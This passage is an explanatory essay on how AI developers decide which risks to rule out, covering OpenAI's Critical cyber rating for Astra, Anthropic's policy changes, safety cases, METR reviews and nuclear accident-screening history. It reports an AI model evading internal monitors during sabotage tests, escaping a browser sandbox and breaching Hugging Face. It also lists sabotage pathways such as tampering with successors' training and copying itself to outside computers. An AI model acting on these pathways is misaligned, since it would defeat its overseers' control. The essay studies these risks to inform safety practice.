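OpenAI made much the same decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could use a web browser and carry out long tasks. It treated the system as High in biology, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. In June, as its models approached the threshold, OpenAI had already described the safeguards, expert advice and extra testing it was preparing.

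Neither company yet knows whether it was right, because the trial by Hong and colleagues, which used models from the same period, did not settle the question.

### Astra

In the third case, by contrast, OpenAI said on 7 August 2026 that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. A model is Critical if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal. OpenAI's evidence was a few days of internal test results and the opinions of experts.

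The pause covered only internal work that did not meet the new security requirements, which included isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger encryption. OpenAI also began to monitor every use of Astra as an agent, including during training.

After the Hugging Face breach, in which Astra played no part, OpenAI separately stopped some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including some of Astra's. It held back larger runs for future versions for longer, and restarted the main one on 28 August.

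In continued testing, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen the answers in training, the evaluators built a new version from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did far better on this version than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer running it. On 1 September, 25 days after the first statement, OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical.

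This evidence is much stronger than anything the companies had in biology, because the test was so close to the actual harm. An evaluator can let a model attack a real browser on an isolated computer and see whether it gets in, but cannot test a chatbot's biological advice by having a novice release a virus. A developer that cannot rule out a cyber capability can therefore expect to find out fairly soon whether its model has it, but uncertainty about a biological capability may last for years.

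OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work. OpenAI planned to give more defenders access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Everyone else got a model with stricter refusals and a monitor that could halt suspicious actions. In a test of attempts to trick models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

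The burden of proof was lighter for this decision than for the August one. To release the model, OpenAI had to believe that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It did not have to rule out that they would fail. The system card reports that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when evaluators told it to carry out sabotage. The "cannot rule out" standard applies to when safeguards are necessary, not to whether they are good enough.

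### From safety levels to strong arguments

A threshold separates models that need more safeguards from those that do not. For sabotage by misaligned AI, Anthropic's current policy instead recommends a sliding standard, under which a developer needs more evidence as the risk becomes harder to rule out.

While the risk is "merely plausible", the developer might only have to show that its system is not competent enough to tamper with a successor's training undetected. Once that is no longer clear, Anthropic expects some combination of limits on the system's access, reviews of the code it writes, monitoring, and evidence that it does not tend to deceive people. If AI systems come to do much of the research, they may also produce much of the evidence about their own safety, and the developer then has to consider whether they have manipulated it.

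This avoids a sudden jump in requirements at a threshold that nobody can locate exactly. However, the evidence gets harder to collect just as the developer needs more of it, because a system capable of subtle sabotage may also be capable of hiding it. The standard is only a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic expects to meet it but does not guarantee it.

The sliding standard is part of a larger change in version 3 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026. Earlier versions specified safeguards for future levels of capability. Version 3 instead calls for a "strong argument" that, for example, using or stealing a model will not make people significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic had found lists of controls for future models "overly rigid", since nobody knows yet which controls those models will need. It still uses the term ASL-3 for existing safeguards.

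Incentives were another reason. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of the research organisation GovAI, explains that under the old policy, reaching a higher threshold could require very costly safeguards or even a pause. Anthropic therefore had a motive not to declare that a model had reached one. The "cannot rule out" standard is especially vulnerable to this problem, because the company that pays for the safeguards also judges whether its own doubts are serious enough to require them.

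Version 3 reduces the temptation by making the declaration commit Anthropic to less. Anthropic no longer implies that it will pause whenever it cannot keep risks acceptable. If it has an extremely capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it requires itself to make a strong argument and promises to delay until it can do so. If all its competitors have strong safeguards, it promises to match them. Otherwise, it aims to make a strong argument but does not require one.

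Many readers objected in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the policy. One commenter recalled that Anthropic employees had described the old policy as binding the company to a mast. Another argued that people had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards over time, not to remove the "if-then" structure that was the point of the policy, and that some had made career decisions because of it. A third objection was that a company hasn't made a commitment if it can change it whenever it becomes inconvenient.

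Karnofsky replied that people should expect a completely new kind of policy to change dramatically, and that he had always discussed escape clauses. The old policy did contain one, in a footnote that would have let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors did not match them. But Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic let people believe the pause commitment was binding. They still came to view the change fairly positively, because they doubted Anthropic would ever have paused and preferred an honest policy to one it would not follow.

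*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with the pace of development. This is a smaller step than the pause on development that the old policy implied, and because the pause is voluntary, Anthropic can end it when it chooses. Still, it counts against the fear that Anthropic would never slow down unless a rule forced it to.

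### When the tests saturate

As models improve, developers will be able to rule out fewer risks. The "cannot rule out" standard could then require safeguards for every new model, or companies could loosen it to avoid that, and there are signs of both.

Biology is the clearest example of a standard that has become permanent. Fourteen months after the decision on ChatGPT agent, OpenAI still treated Astra as High only as a precaution. Astra scored above the worrying level on three of the four tests, but OpenAI says that two of these may be saturated and that it may retire them. It has not ruled out changing its conclusion after laboratory studies. Anthropic has gone further and promised to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections against known weapons. In practice, the companies' leading models now include these safeguards as standard, regardless of new test results.

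The standard is still useful. It has become a minimum level of protection, which is reasonable if the safeguards are not too burdensome. It also does not yet apply to every capability. OpenAI ruled out Critical capability in biology for Astra, after replacing two of its three older tests with three new ones that it considers more informative. Astra also fell short of High in AI self-improvement. A developer can keep the standard meaningful if it writes harder tests faster than its models learn to pass them.

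A company can instead loosen a standard, as Anthropic does in its threshold for automated research. The company considers the threshold met if it observes or expects AI progress at twice its earlier rate and automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase. Automation need only be a plausible cause, but Anthropic must determine that the doubling has happened or will happen, not just be unable to rule it out.

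That difference became important in the summer of 2026. Anthropic's best tests of research tasks had saturated, according to the ai.rud.is post, so the company had to rely more on its overall rate of progress. Its August risk report put the acceleration below a factor of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it "plausible" that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not. METR's evaluators calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the report, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). Under the rule that Anthropic applied to Claude Opus 4, this much doubt would have been enough for the company to add safeguards.

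Anthropic had also revised the definition on 8 July, a week before the date the report covers. It clarified that the threshold is not met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if dramatically faster than it would be without AI. Anthropic reasoned that the trend might then simply continue, whereas the threshold is meant to catch self-reinforcing progress. The revision was public and the reasoning is coherent. The revision also made the threshold harder to reach when the company was close to it, just as the change to ASL-3 had made that standard easier to meet.

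But Anthropic eventually made the decision, stating in a 10 November filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Zinner points out that measurements of progress lag because the research behind a model is finished before anyone can test it. Anthropic had admitted a week before the filing that it had noticed a significant acceleration in the past only after it happened. Acting on a forecast is therefore another kind of safety buffer.

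A forecast is harder for outsiders to check than a test score. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, and Zinner notes that the redactions covered forecasts for future models. It is also unclear how much the declaration changes. Anthropic's policy requires a full external review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a model that crosses this threshold, but the company said on 9 November that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably had not crossed it.

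## How does a safety case decide which scenarios must be ruled out?

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe. Engineers have long written them, and Anthropic's Risk Reports take much the same form. Before a developer can make a "strong argument" that a model is safe, it has to decide which dangers the argument will cover, because the argument can rule out only the scenarios its writers have thought of and chosen to include.

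### From oil platforms to AI models

Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan write in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Offshore oil and gas followed in 1992, four years after explosions on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people, and the railways soon afterwards. The Ministry of Defence uses safety cases for military equipment, including aircraft.

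An offshore platform that obeys every rule in an inspector's rulebook, such as having enough fire pumps, may still be dangerous if no rule covers its particular problem. Safety case regulations therefore make the operator, who knows the platform best, find the dangers and convince the regulator that the precautions are good enough. This means the operator also writes the first list of dangers the safety case must address.

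A safety case for an oil platform would have these parts:

- Top claim: the platform is safe enough to operate.
- Operating context: where the platform stands, how many people work there and in what weather. The claim holds only under these conditions.
- Hazard list: gas leaks, fires, ship collisions, helicopter crashes and so on.
- Sub-claims: usually one or more for each hazard, such as that the crew can shut off a gas leak before it ignites.
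- Evidence: test records for the gas detectors, engineering calculations, results of drills.
- *Defeaters*: specific reasons to doubt a claim, such as that every drill took place in daylight.

The writers have to judge plausibility twice, first when they decide which hazards to list and later when they decide whether a doubt has been answered well enough. The operator in this example could answer the doubt about daylight with one night drill or with ten, or could argue that the emergency lighting makes darkness unimportant. British practice gives some guidance on when to stop, because it requires the operator to reduce each risk until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

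To build the hazard list, engineers can use methods such as failure modes and effects analysis, in which they go through a machine part by part and ask how each part could fail. This works well for a pump, but a general-purpose AI model has no parts list that corresponds to the things people might do with it.

Feakins and colleagues give the example of an AI system that pursues a slightly wrong goal. Does this become a hazard only when it could cause billions of dollars of damage, or as soon as someone could reasonably foresee deaths? And who decides? Their sample safety case argues that an AI system will not lead to a catastrophe by addressing only two hazards: deception by the system, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The sample is only an illustration, but readers could not tell from the top claim alone that the case covers so few hazards.

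### Removing doubts one by one

The writers of a safety case can judge how confident to be in a claim by counting the doubts that remain. In *eliminative argumentation*, which John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein of Carnegie Mellon University set out in 2015, the safety case's writers list the reasons why a claim might be false and then try to remove them. A doubt may concern the claim itself (the crew failed to stop a leak last year), the evidence (the detector was faulty during the test) or the step from the evidence to the claim (a detector that works in a laboratory may not work in a gale).

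This is useful because it stops people from collecting evidence that doesn't help answer an open question. For example, ten more daylight drills would add to the file but wouldn't show what happens at night.

The method's weakness is that unlisted doubts don't lower confidence. If one team lists 20 doubts and removes 17, while another lists four and removes them all, the second team has no known doubts left, but it may have stopped looking sooner. A team that wants to finish also has a reason not to look very hard, since each new doubt weakens its case until someone answers it.

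### A small AI case

The simplest safety case for an AI model is an *inability argument*, an argument that the model could not cause the harm even without safeguards. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) presents one for cyberattacks. A smaller version might start from the claim that a model cannot materially help a novice cause a large cyber incident.

The developer first separates familiar kinds of attack from new ones, then splits the familiar ones by actor, route and target. One actor (the novice), three routes and three targets make nine branches. Goemans and colleagues advise developers to test at least the "easiest" branches, which need the least sophisticated abilities. They reason that a model unable to help with these is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere.

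As in biology, the developer relies on substitute tasks. For software flaws, these are often "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the player must find a hidden string of characters in a deliberately weakened system. The developer also needs to know how well people do without the model. The developer can rule out the branch if a novice with the model still falls short of a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next level of skill.

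In the table below, the first and last rows follow the template, and the middle two are invented examples.

| Branch | Evidence | A listed doubt |
|---|---|---|
| A novice finds and uses software flaws at a power company | puzzle scores stay below the apprentice's level | evaluators may have picked puzzles the model does badly on |
| A novice tricks hospital staff into revealing passwords | a trial compares messages written with and without the model | staff in a trial may be more alert than on a busy ward |
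| A novice spreads malicious software among small firms | the model fails tests on an isolated network | separate tests may not show what it can do when it combines skills |
| Someone uses a new kind of attack | the developer monitors use after release and has an emergency plan | the harm may come faster than the developer can respond |

Even if every test goes well, the split leaves out several scenarios. A novice might launch 10,000 attacks instead of ten without becoming more skilled, and a test of skill would show no change. Another novice might trick an employee into giving up a password and then use it to exploit a software flaw, which combines two branches that the developer tested separately.

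The safety case also leaves out skilled attackers, because its top claim mentions only novices. Testing the easiest branches does not necessarily cover them, because an expert may be able to use a partial answer that would leave a novice stuck. Similarly, people with some university biology may gain more from AI than complete beginners do.

The split also assumes a human attacker. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues described attacks by AI systems acting on their own as speculative and left them, along with larger numbers of attacks, for future research. Less than two years later, an unreleased OpenAI model breached Hugging Face.

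Dividing a safety case's top claim differently leaves out different scenarios. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) gives a sample case that divides the top claim into "red lines", dangerous capabilities that the model must not have. This makes it easier to include scenarios in which a model acts alone, but it could miss a harm that comes from several modest abilities together.

The branches also have to be safe in combination, because a developer could find each one acceptable and still have an unacceptable total risk. If each of nine independent branches had a 1% chance of leading to a large incident within a year, the chance of at least one such incident would be about 9%.

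In their safety case template, Goemans and colleagues deal with missing scenarios by adding a claim to each split that its branches cover everything that matters. This claim is true by definition when attacks are split into familiar and new ones. However, the "new" branch must then include every attack that nobody has thought of, and the evidence for it is a set of plans to notice such attacks and react. Feakins and colleagues object that the template gives no argument connecting this evidence to the claim it is meant to support.

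Goemans and colleagues assume, without evidence, that two later splits are complete. One of these assumptions is that they have identified every important way a test could understate a model's ability. They acknowledge the lack of evidence, and call uncertainty about completeness "perhaps the core challenge" for AI safety cases.

Google's framework contains a short inability argument. If a model reaches none of the company's thresholds, Google treats the risk as acceptable because the model should lack the abilities needed to contribute substantially to serious harm. This argument depends on the quality of Google's list of "main foreseeable paths" to such harm.

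For cyberattacks, Astra has outgrown the inability argument, so OpenAI has to rely on its safeguards instead.

### How Anthropic chose its pathways

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* is close to a full safety case for a real model, Claude Opus 4. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) describe it as practice for obligations the company might face later. The report covers sabotage by the model itself. Anthropic (2025) lists nine pathways and estimates, for each, how often the model would have to misbehave and how difficult the hardest steps would be.

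| Pathway | How often | How difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Doing safety research badly across many tasks | often | low |
| Sabotaging a few important safety projects | rarely | high |
| Planting weaknesses in code for later models to use | rarely | high |
| Tampering with the training data of later models | moderately often | moderate |
| Leaking the company's secrets | rarely | low |
| Copying itself to outside computers and operating there | rarely | high |
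| Running unmonitored on the company's own computers | moderately often | high |
| Sabotaging research at other AI developers | varies | varies |
| Skewing decisions in major governments | often | moderate |

None of these pathways is itself a catastrophe. Anthropic chose them because it expects the overwhelming majority of the relevant risk to involve one of them, or a similar pathway that the same precautions would address. It calls the list "sufficiently representative", meaning that a strong case against each pathway would give fairly high assurance overall.

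Anthropic does not claim the list is complete, and admits that nobody understands these risks deeply. It relies instead on three general claims about Claude Opus 4: the model is unreliable at complex tasks longer than tens of minutes, it cannot reliably hide what it is doing on such tasks, and it is unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. If these claims are true, an unlisted scenario that needs long, skilful work should fail for the same reasons as the listed ones.

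This addresses the problem of missing scenarios better than a longer list would. Anthropic acknowledges that it works less well for a scenario that needs only one simple action. Leaking secrets, the pathway Anthropic was least able to rule out, is one such scenario. Leaks are also an odd item on the list, because they raise the risk of catastrophe only if Anthropic's success lowers it. Anthropic states this assumption openly, but its critics might reject it.

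From the start, Anthropic left out scenarios in which deliberate harm by people plays a central role, as well as lesser faults such as flattering users. It concentrated on use inside the company because a model is likely to get its most powerful access there first. It also said that it is less able to measure the risks from outside customers, though this was not a major reason for giving them less attention.

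Anthropic concluded that the risk was "very low but not negligible". It gave no figure, because its staff did not understand the pathways well enough to agree on one.

For Claude Opus 4.6, in early 2026, Anthropic listed eight pathways and reached the same verdict. By August its rating for misalignment had risen from "very low" to "low", as ai.rud.is reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from that month uses more finely graded wording, calling it "very unlikely", for example, that a model has severe, unnoticed misalignment across many kinds of situation. Anthropic supports this claim with four lines of evidence, and says that each alone makes such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

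Several modest pieces of evidence can justify a stronger conclusion, but only if they are independent. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has hidden misalignment, and the model passes two tests that would each cut the odds fivefold on their own. If the tests are independent, the chance falls to about 1%. If a misaligned model that passed one test would also pass the other, the second test adds no evidence and the chance falls only to about 5%.

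In the August report, Anthropic also treats its choice of scenarios as a separate claim, "Threat modeling is sufficient", and spends about two pages on it. The four limitations listed in the same part of the report all concern hidden traits or abilities a model might have, not pathways Anthropic might have missed. Anthropic does include a claim about misalignment that someone deliberately builds into a model, although the 2025 report had set aside deliberate harm by humans.

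### What METR disputed

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agrees that the risk was very low and accepts that low risk on all nine pathways would mean low sabotage risk overall. Most of its objections are to the evidence.

METR thought the model might have misaligned aims that did not appear in its written reasoning, and might recognise tests more often than Anthropic assumed. Either would make Anthropic's monitoring and behavioural tests less reassuring. METR also said Anthropic had not explained its difficulty ratings, mainly for sabotaging safety projects and tampering with training data. These ratings matter because Anthropic treats difficulty as a reason for confidence. METR noted that such sabotage might conceivably be within reach of current models if a company took no precautions.

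A smaller objection, more directly about the choice of scenarios, was that Anthropic had considered how a model might slow down or spoil particular pieces of safety research but had paid too little attention to how it might steer a team towards the wrong research.

The review also led Anthropic to change the report. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the final version listed three significant issues and nine minor ones. Anthropic at first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

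METR, an outside reviewer, found a more serious gap in the automated research section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic did not adequately support its conclusion and missed a scenario close to one it had listed, in which AI greatly accelerates research before it can fully automate it. After an exchange with Anthropic, METR (2026) expected the company to change the public report.

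### The Nimrod

On 2 September 2006 a British military patrol aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had completed a safety case for the Nimrod the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official Nimrod Review of 2009, concluded that the safety case had missed the key dangers and that a careful one would have prevented the loss.

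Haddon-Cave found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for about 30 years. The safety case became paperwork to confirm what they already believed. BAE Systems failed to resolve many of the hazards it listed, leaving about 40% "open" and about 30% "unclassified".

The most serious criticism of safety cases is that people who write one to reach a conclusion tend to find the hazards they can answer. They can do this without being dishonest, because hazards with good evidence against them are easy to add and an unanswered one delays the project and may stop it. Feakins and colleagues call the result "paper safety". They also report that Greenblatt, a critic of AI safety cases, thinks the method harms people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence.

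We can't estimate how often safety cases go wrong from the Nimrod, a single case known because it failed. The aircraft was also decades old when work on its safety case began. Feakins and colleagues think a safety case should begin with a system's design and continue until the system goes out of use. They compare AI models to aircraft engines, which are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, not because they passed a final test. By that standard, many AI safety cases share the Nimrod's fault, since developers write them after building the model.

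AI evaluators may also be tempted to trust a model's good record. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's verdict on Claude Opus 4.6, although it found several of the supporting claims weak. It relied partly on the weeks the model had already been in use without serious trouble. Those weeks are reasonable evidence against a common fault, but much weaker evidence against sabotage that a model would attempt only rarely. In a second review, METR (2026) disagreed with Anthropic mainly about how well the company's tests would detect misalignment.

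### Can anyone make the list more honest?

Outside review does not guarantee a sound safety case. The Nimrod's had an independent adviser, QinetiQ, which Haddon-Cave also criticised. The value of a review depends heavily on what reviewers can see and publish. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's own internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing. Two weeks later, METR reviewed the automated research section with extensive private data and the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything. Some developers have since given outside assessors continuing access.

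Reviewers also need to look beyond the list they receive. Under Anthropic's policy, they consider whether a report has enough information to assess "the identified risks", how strong its reasoning is, where they disagree and how the company could reduce risk. They can point out a missing scenario, but searching for one is not specifically part of their task. METR chose the scenario itself for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risk of "rogue deployment", in which AI agents run without their developer's control, at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. This takes the choice away from the company under review, though METR can miss scenarios too.

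A company can also require criticism from its own staff. Under Anthropic's policy, those who write a Risk Report must seek internal criticism. This goes with the report to the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy, who decide whether the assessment is adequate. The board also sees the criticism, and at least 200 employees see the full report. For the 2025 pilot, Anthropic published a review by its stress-testing team. The August 2026 report includes a review by Claude, though Claude is not an independent reviewer.

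Some AI researchers would also have someone write a "risk case", the best argument that the system is dangerous, to read alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues are sceptical, noting that risk cases began as a replacement for safety cases and that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected them. Even so, someone whose job is to show that a model is dangerous has a reason to look for hazards without easy answers.

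Finally, a developer can state in advance what would invalidate its safety case. In its 2025 report, Anthropic wrote that its case might no longer hold if the company widely deployed a newly trained model without a new audit, if a study showed that a similar model could pass every audit and still carry out one of the pathways, or if a new technique more than halved a model's failure rate on a sabotage test. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.1 was still covered by the case, but that Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 were not.

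Conditions like these make it harder for a company to keep using an old argument after the facts have changed. But several of Anthropic's conditions refer only to the pathways already on its list, so discovering a tenth pathway would not meet them. Goemans and colleagues' template is better here because it requires the developer to revise the case if monitoring reveals a new kind of attack. Someone still has to notice the attack, though, and it may have done its damage by then.

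## How do engineers decide which accidents are credible?

Anthropic's staff chose nine sabotage pathways mostly by judgement, and nobody could show that nine was enough. Engineers have the same difficulty with reactors, aircraft and dams, whose worst accidents are also rare or have never happened. But they have had much longer to turn their judgement into rules.

The rules follow two traditions, one that fixes a worst case and one that sets a probability cut-off. A town that builds a sea wall could make it one metre higher than the highest tide on record, which requires only the town's records. Or it could make the wall high enough that the sea would come over it only once in 10,000 years on average, which requires somebody to estimate the odds of storms that no one has seen. American nuclear regulators began with fixed worst cases, spent decades trying to estimate probabilities, and now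 use both.

### The maximum credible accident

In the late 1940s, the main protection against a reactor accident was distance. A committee led by the physicist Edward Teller proposed keeping people out of a zone around each reactor, with a radius in miles equal to 0.01 times the square root of the reactor's power in kilowatts. Bartel (2016) writes in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* that this came to five miles for a 250-megawatt reactor at Hanford, a remote weapons site, and that the formula soon proved unworkable even there. Under the formula, a modern reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat would need about 17 miles.

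By 1962 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the first US nuclear regulator, let a strong containment building take the place of much of the distance. To work out how much distance a reactor still needed, engineers imagined a *maximum credible accident*. In *Calculation of Distance Factors for Power and Test Reactor Sites*, DiNunno, Anderson and colleagues (1962) define it as an accident whose hazard no other accident "considered credible during the lifetime of the facility" would exceed. For a water-cooled reactor, they fixed the assumptions:

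- A major pipe breaks completely, the cooling water escapes and the fuel melts.
- All the noble gases in the core, half the halogens (such as iodine) and 1% of the solids enter the building.
- Half of that iodine sticks to surfaces and the rest stays in the air.
- The building leaks 0.1% of its contents a day.
- Someone who stands at the edge of the exclusion area for the first two hours must receive no more than 25 rem of radiation to the whole body, or 300 rem to the thyroid gland.

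On these assumptions, a quarter of the core's iodine is in the air inside the building, and about one part in 48,000 of the core's iodine escapes in two hours. The designer moves the boundary outwards until the dose there is low enough.

Two engineers working independently will get much the same distance by this method, and neither has to estimate any probabilities. Some of the assumptions were also cautious. DiNunno and colleagues left out the effect of sprays and filters, which they thought could cut the airborne iodine by a further factor of 10 to 1,000.

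But DiNunno and colleagues did not define "credible", the word that determined which accidents were considered. Anything worse than the maximum credible accident had to have an "exceedingly small" probability, and they gave no figure for this. They admitted that their assumptions involved a good deal of judgement, and noted that the resulting distances were "generally consistent with current siting practices". To that extent, the calculation confirmed choices that regulators had already made.

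The regulators did not fully trust the label either. Because worse accidents were conceivable, the AEC also required extra distance between a reactor and the nearest large population. Under an early set of siting criteria in the archive of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which replaced the AEC as regulator in 1975, even the most serious accident possible, "not normally considered credible", should not kill a catastrophic number of people. This is a good precaution for anyone who uses a fixed worst case, since it limits the damage if the screening is wrong.

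### Inside and outside the design basis

The maximum credible accident later became known as a *design-basis accident*. A plant's *design basis* is the set of accidents and natural events it must be able to withstand. Bartel's example of a credible starting point for an accident is the loss of outside electricity, and his example of a possible but not credible one is a meteor strike.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Severe Accident Regulatory Decisions* (2025) sorts abnormal events into three groups.

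| Event | How often | What the plant must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipated occurrence | at least once in the plant's life | return to service with no fuel damage |
| Design-basis accident | not expected in the plant's life | keep releases within limits, though some fuel may suffer damage |
| Severe accident, "beyond design basis" | very rarely, after several failures | historically, meet only a few direct requirements |

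"Beyond design basis" is a regulatory category, and putting an accident in it does not make the accident rarer. Wellock (2021), the NRC's historian, describes in *The Origins of The Reactor Safety Study* how easily people forgot this. In 1966, experts reviewing two large new plants realised that a molten core might burn through the reactor vessel and breach the containment building. An AEC task force endorsed the industry's solution of making the emergency cooling so reliable that a meltdown would not be credible. An industry group called research into extreme accidents unnecessary because a major meltdown "would not be permitted to occur".

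The AEC then moved its safety research away from molten cores and towards tests of emergency cooling. Excluding meltdowns meant that it learned less about them, just as developers learn less about the AI capabilities they drop from their lists. The AEC's advisory committee objected, and in 1968 asked for a vigorous programme of research on meltdowns.

The AEC also left the worst accidents out of its environmental impact statements because it judged their probability to be one in 100 million. The Environmental Protection Agency wanted the reasons for that judgement. In 1973 the AEC heard the complaint that if it was telling the world these accidents were incredible, "they should tell the world why they think so".

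### Farmer's curve

F. R. Farmer, a British nuclear expert, had proposed in 1967 considering the whole range of accidents, each with its own probability and consequences, instead of dividing them into credible and incredible. According to Wellock, Farmer disliked the arbitrariness of regulation by design-basis accidents. He drew a curve that set the largest acceptable release of radioactive iodine for each probability.

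Suppose a regulator will accept a release of 1,000 units once in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. If a release ten times larger had to be ten times rarer, each would average 0.1 units a year. But Farmer believed that people mind one large accident more than many small ones, so he made his curve steeper than that. On such a curve, a release of 10,000 units might have to be 30 times rarer, or once in 300,000 years.

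This scheme doesn't exclude any accident because of its label. A huge release requires very strong evidence that it is rare, and a modest release may need attention because it is common. But the regulator needs a probability for every accident, and nobody had reliable ones in 1967.

In 1957, Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that a worst-case reactor accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in damage. After a poll of experts, the Atomic Energy Commission put the odds at about one in a million per reactor per year, but admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure.

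For a 1965 update, a contractor could show from the limited operating records only that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 years. A second method, which combined records with judgement, gave odds between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion a year. The two results differed by a factor of at least 200,000. The AEC's regulatory staff considered the estimates useless, and the agency did not publish the update.

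### Where "one in a million" came from

The AEC first spelled out a numerical goal because of a dispute about emergency shutdowns. When a pump fails or something else goes wrong in a reactor, control rods enter the core and stop the reaction, which engineers call a *scram*. In 1969 a consultant, E. P. Epler, argued that the rods would fail about once in every thousand attempts. General Electric, which built reactors, put the odds of such an accident at less than one in 400 trillion. Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the AEC, called that estimate "nonsense".

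*Draft Summary of ATWS Value-Impact Analyses*, by NRC official Ernst (1978), explains the reasoning behind the AEC's goal. The staff wanted no more than one serious accident in 1,000 years across the country. They assumed 1,000 reactors would eventually be running, so each could have at most a one-in-a-million chance of a serious accident per year. They allotted a tenth of that, one in 10 million, to accidents from failed shutdowns.

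The arithmetic is simple, but it starts from a choice of acceptable accident rate. Nothing in physics or the accident records makes one accident in 1,000 years acceptable and one in 500 years unacceptable. By 1978 the NRC staff expected only about 500 reactors by the end of the century, and they loosened the goal for failed shutdowns to one in a million. The NRC's *Anticipated Transients Without Scram for Light Water Reactors* (1978) acknowledges that one in a million had become a common safety objective although its "genesis is unclear".

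They also estimated how far reactors were from the goal. In nearly 700 reactor-years of operation, they found one potential failure to scram. They put the chance of failure at 3 in 100,000 each time the rods had to work, allowing for some improvement in newer equipment. Reactors seriously needed the rods about six times a year, so the chance of failure was roughly 2 in 10,000 per reactor per year, about 200 times the loosened goal. They recommended new equipment to limit the consequences.

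The goal was useful even though nobody could check whether a reactor had met it. To be 95% confident that a reactor's accident rate was no higher than one in 10 million a year, engineers would need about 30 million reactor-years without an accident, which would take 500 reactors 60,000 years. In *Anticipated Transient Without Scram*, the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American group that often criticises the nuclear industry, compares the AEC's position to having a speed limit but no speedometers. The NRC's staff came to treat the goal as an "aiming point", a way of finding out whether there was a problem.

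### Screening hazards outside the plant

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses similar numbers to decide which outside hazards, such as an explosion at a nearby factory, belong in a plant's design basis. Under its *Evaluation of Potential Accidents* (1981), the designer must include any type of accident expected to cause radiation exposures above the regulatory limits more often than about once in 10 million years. The designer may still leave out a hazard estimated to do so about once in a million years if there are reasonable arguments that the realistic figure is lower.

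The probability covers the whole chain of events. If a factory has a large explosion once in 10,000 years, one such explosion in 100 is strong enough to damage the reactor, and one damaged reactor in ten releases too much radiation, the probability of such a release is one in 10 million a year.

Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) staff justified these values less carefully than they did the goal for failed shutdowns. Ernst observed that the values did not account for accidents that begin inside the plant, and that nobody had derived them from an overall safety objective. The 1981 guidance acknowledges that accurate numbers are hard to get for unprecedented hazards, so reviewers must use judgement. A later NRC review standard keeps both the figure and the reliance on judgement.

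Anyone could get a scenario below a cut-off by dividing it into enough smaller scenarios, so under the guidance reviewers must look at the total chance and may ask for more protection. For example, a plant might be near a factory, a railway, a road and a shipping lane, each with a one-in-10-million chance of causing a blast stronger than the plant can withstand. A designer could dismiss each of the four separately, even though their combined chance is 4 in 10 million.

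The Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses different numbers in other guidance. In one method, it defines "highly unlikely" as less than one in 100,000 per event per year, a limit 100 times its value for outside hazards. The OECD found that nuclear plant assessors internationally use a wide variety of criteria to screen outside hazards.

### The Reactor Safety Study and Three Mile Island

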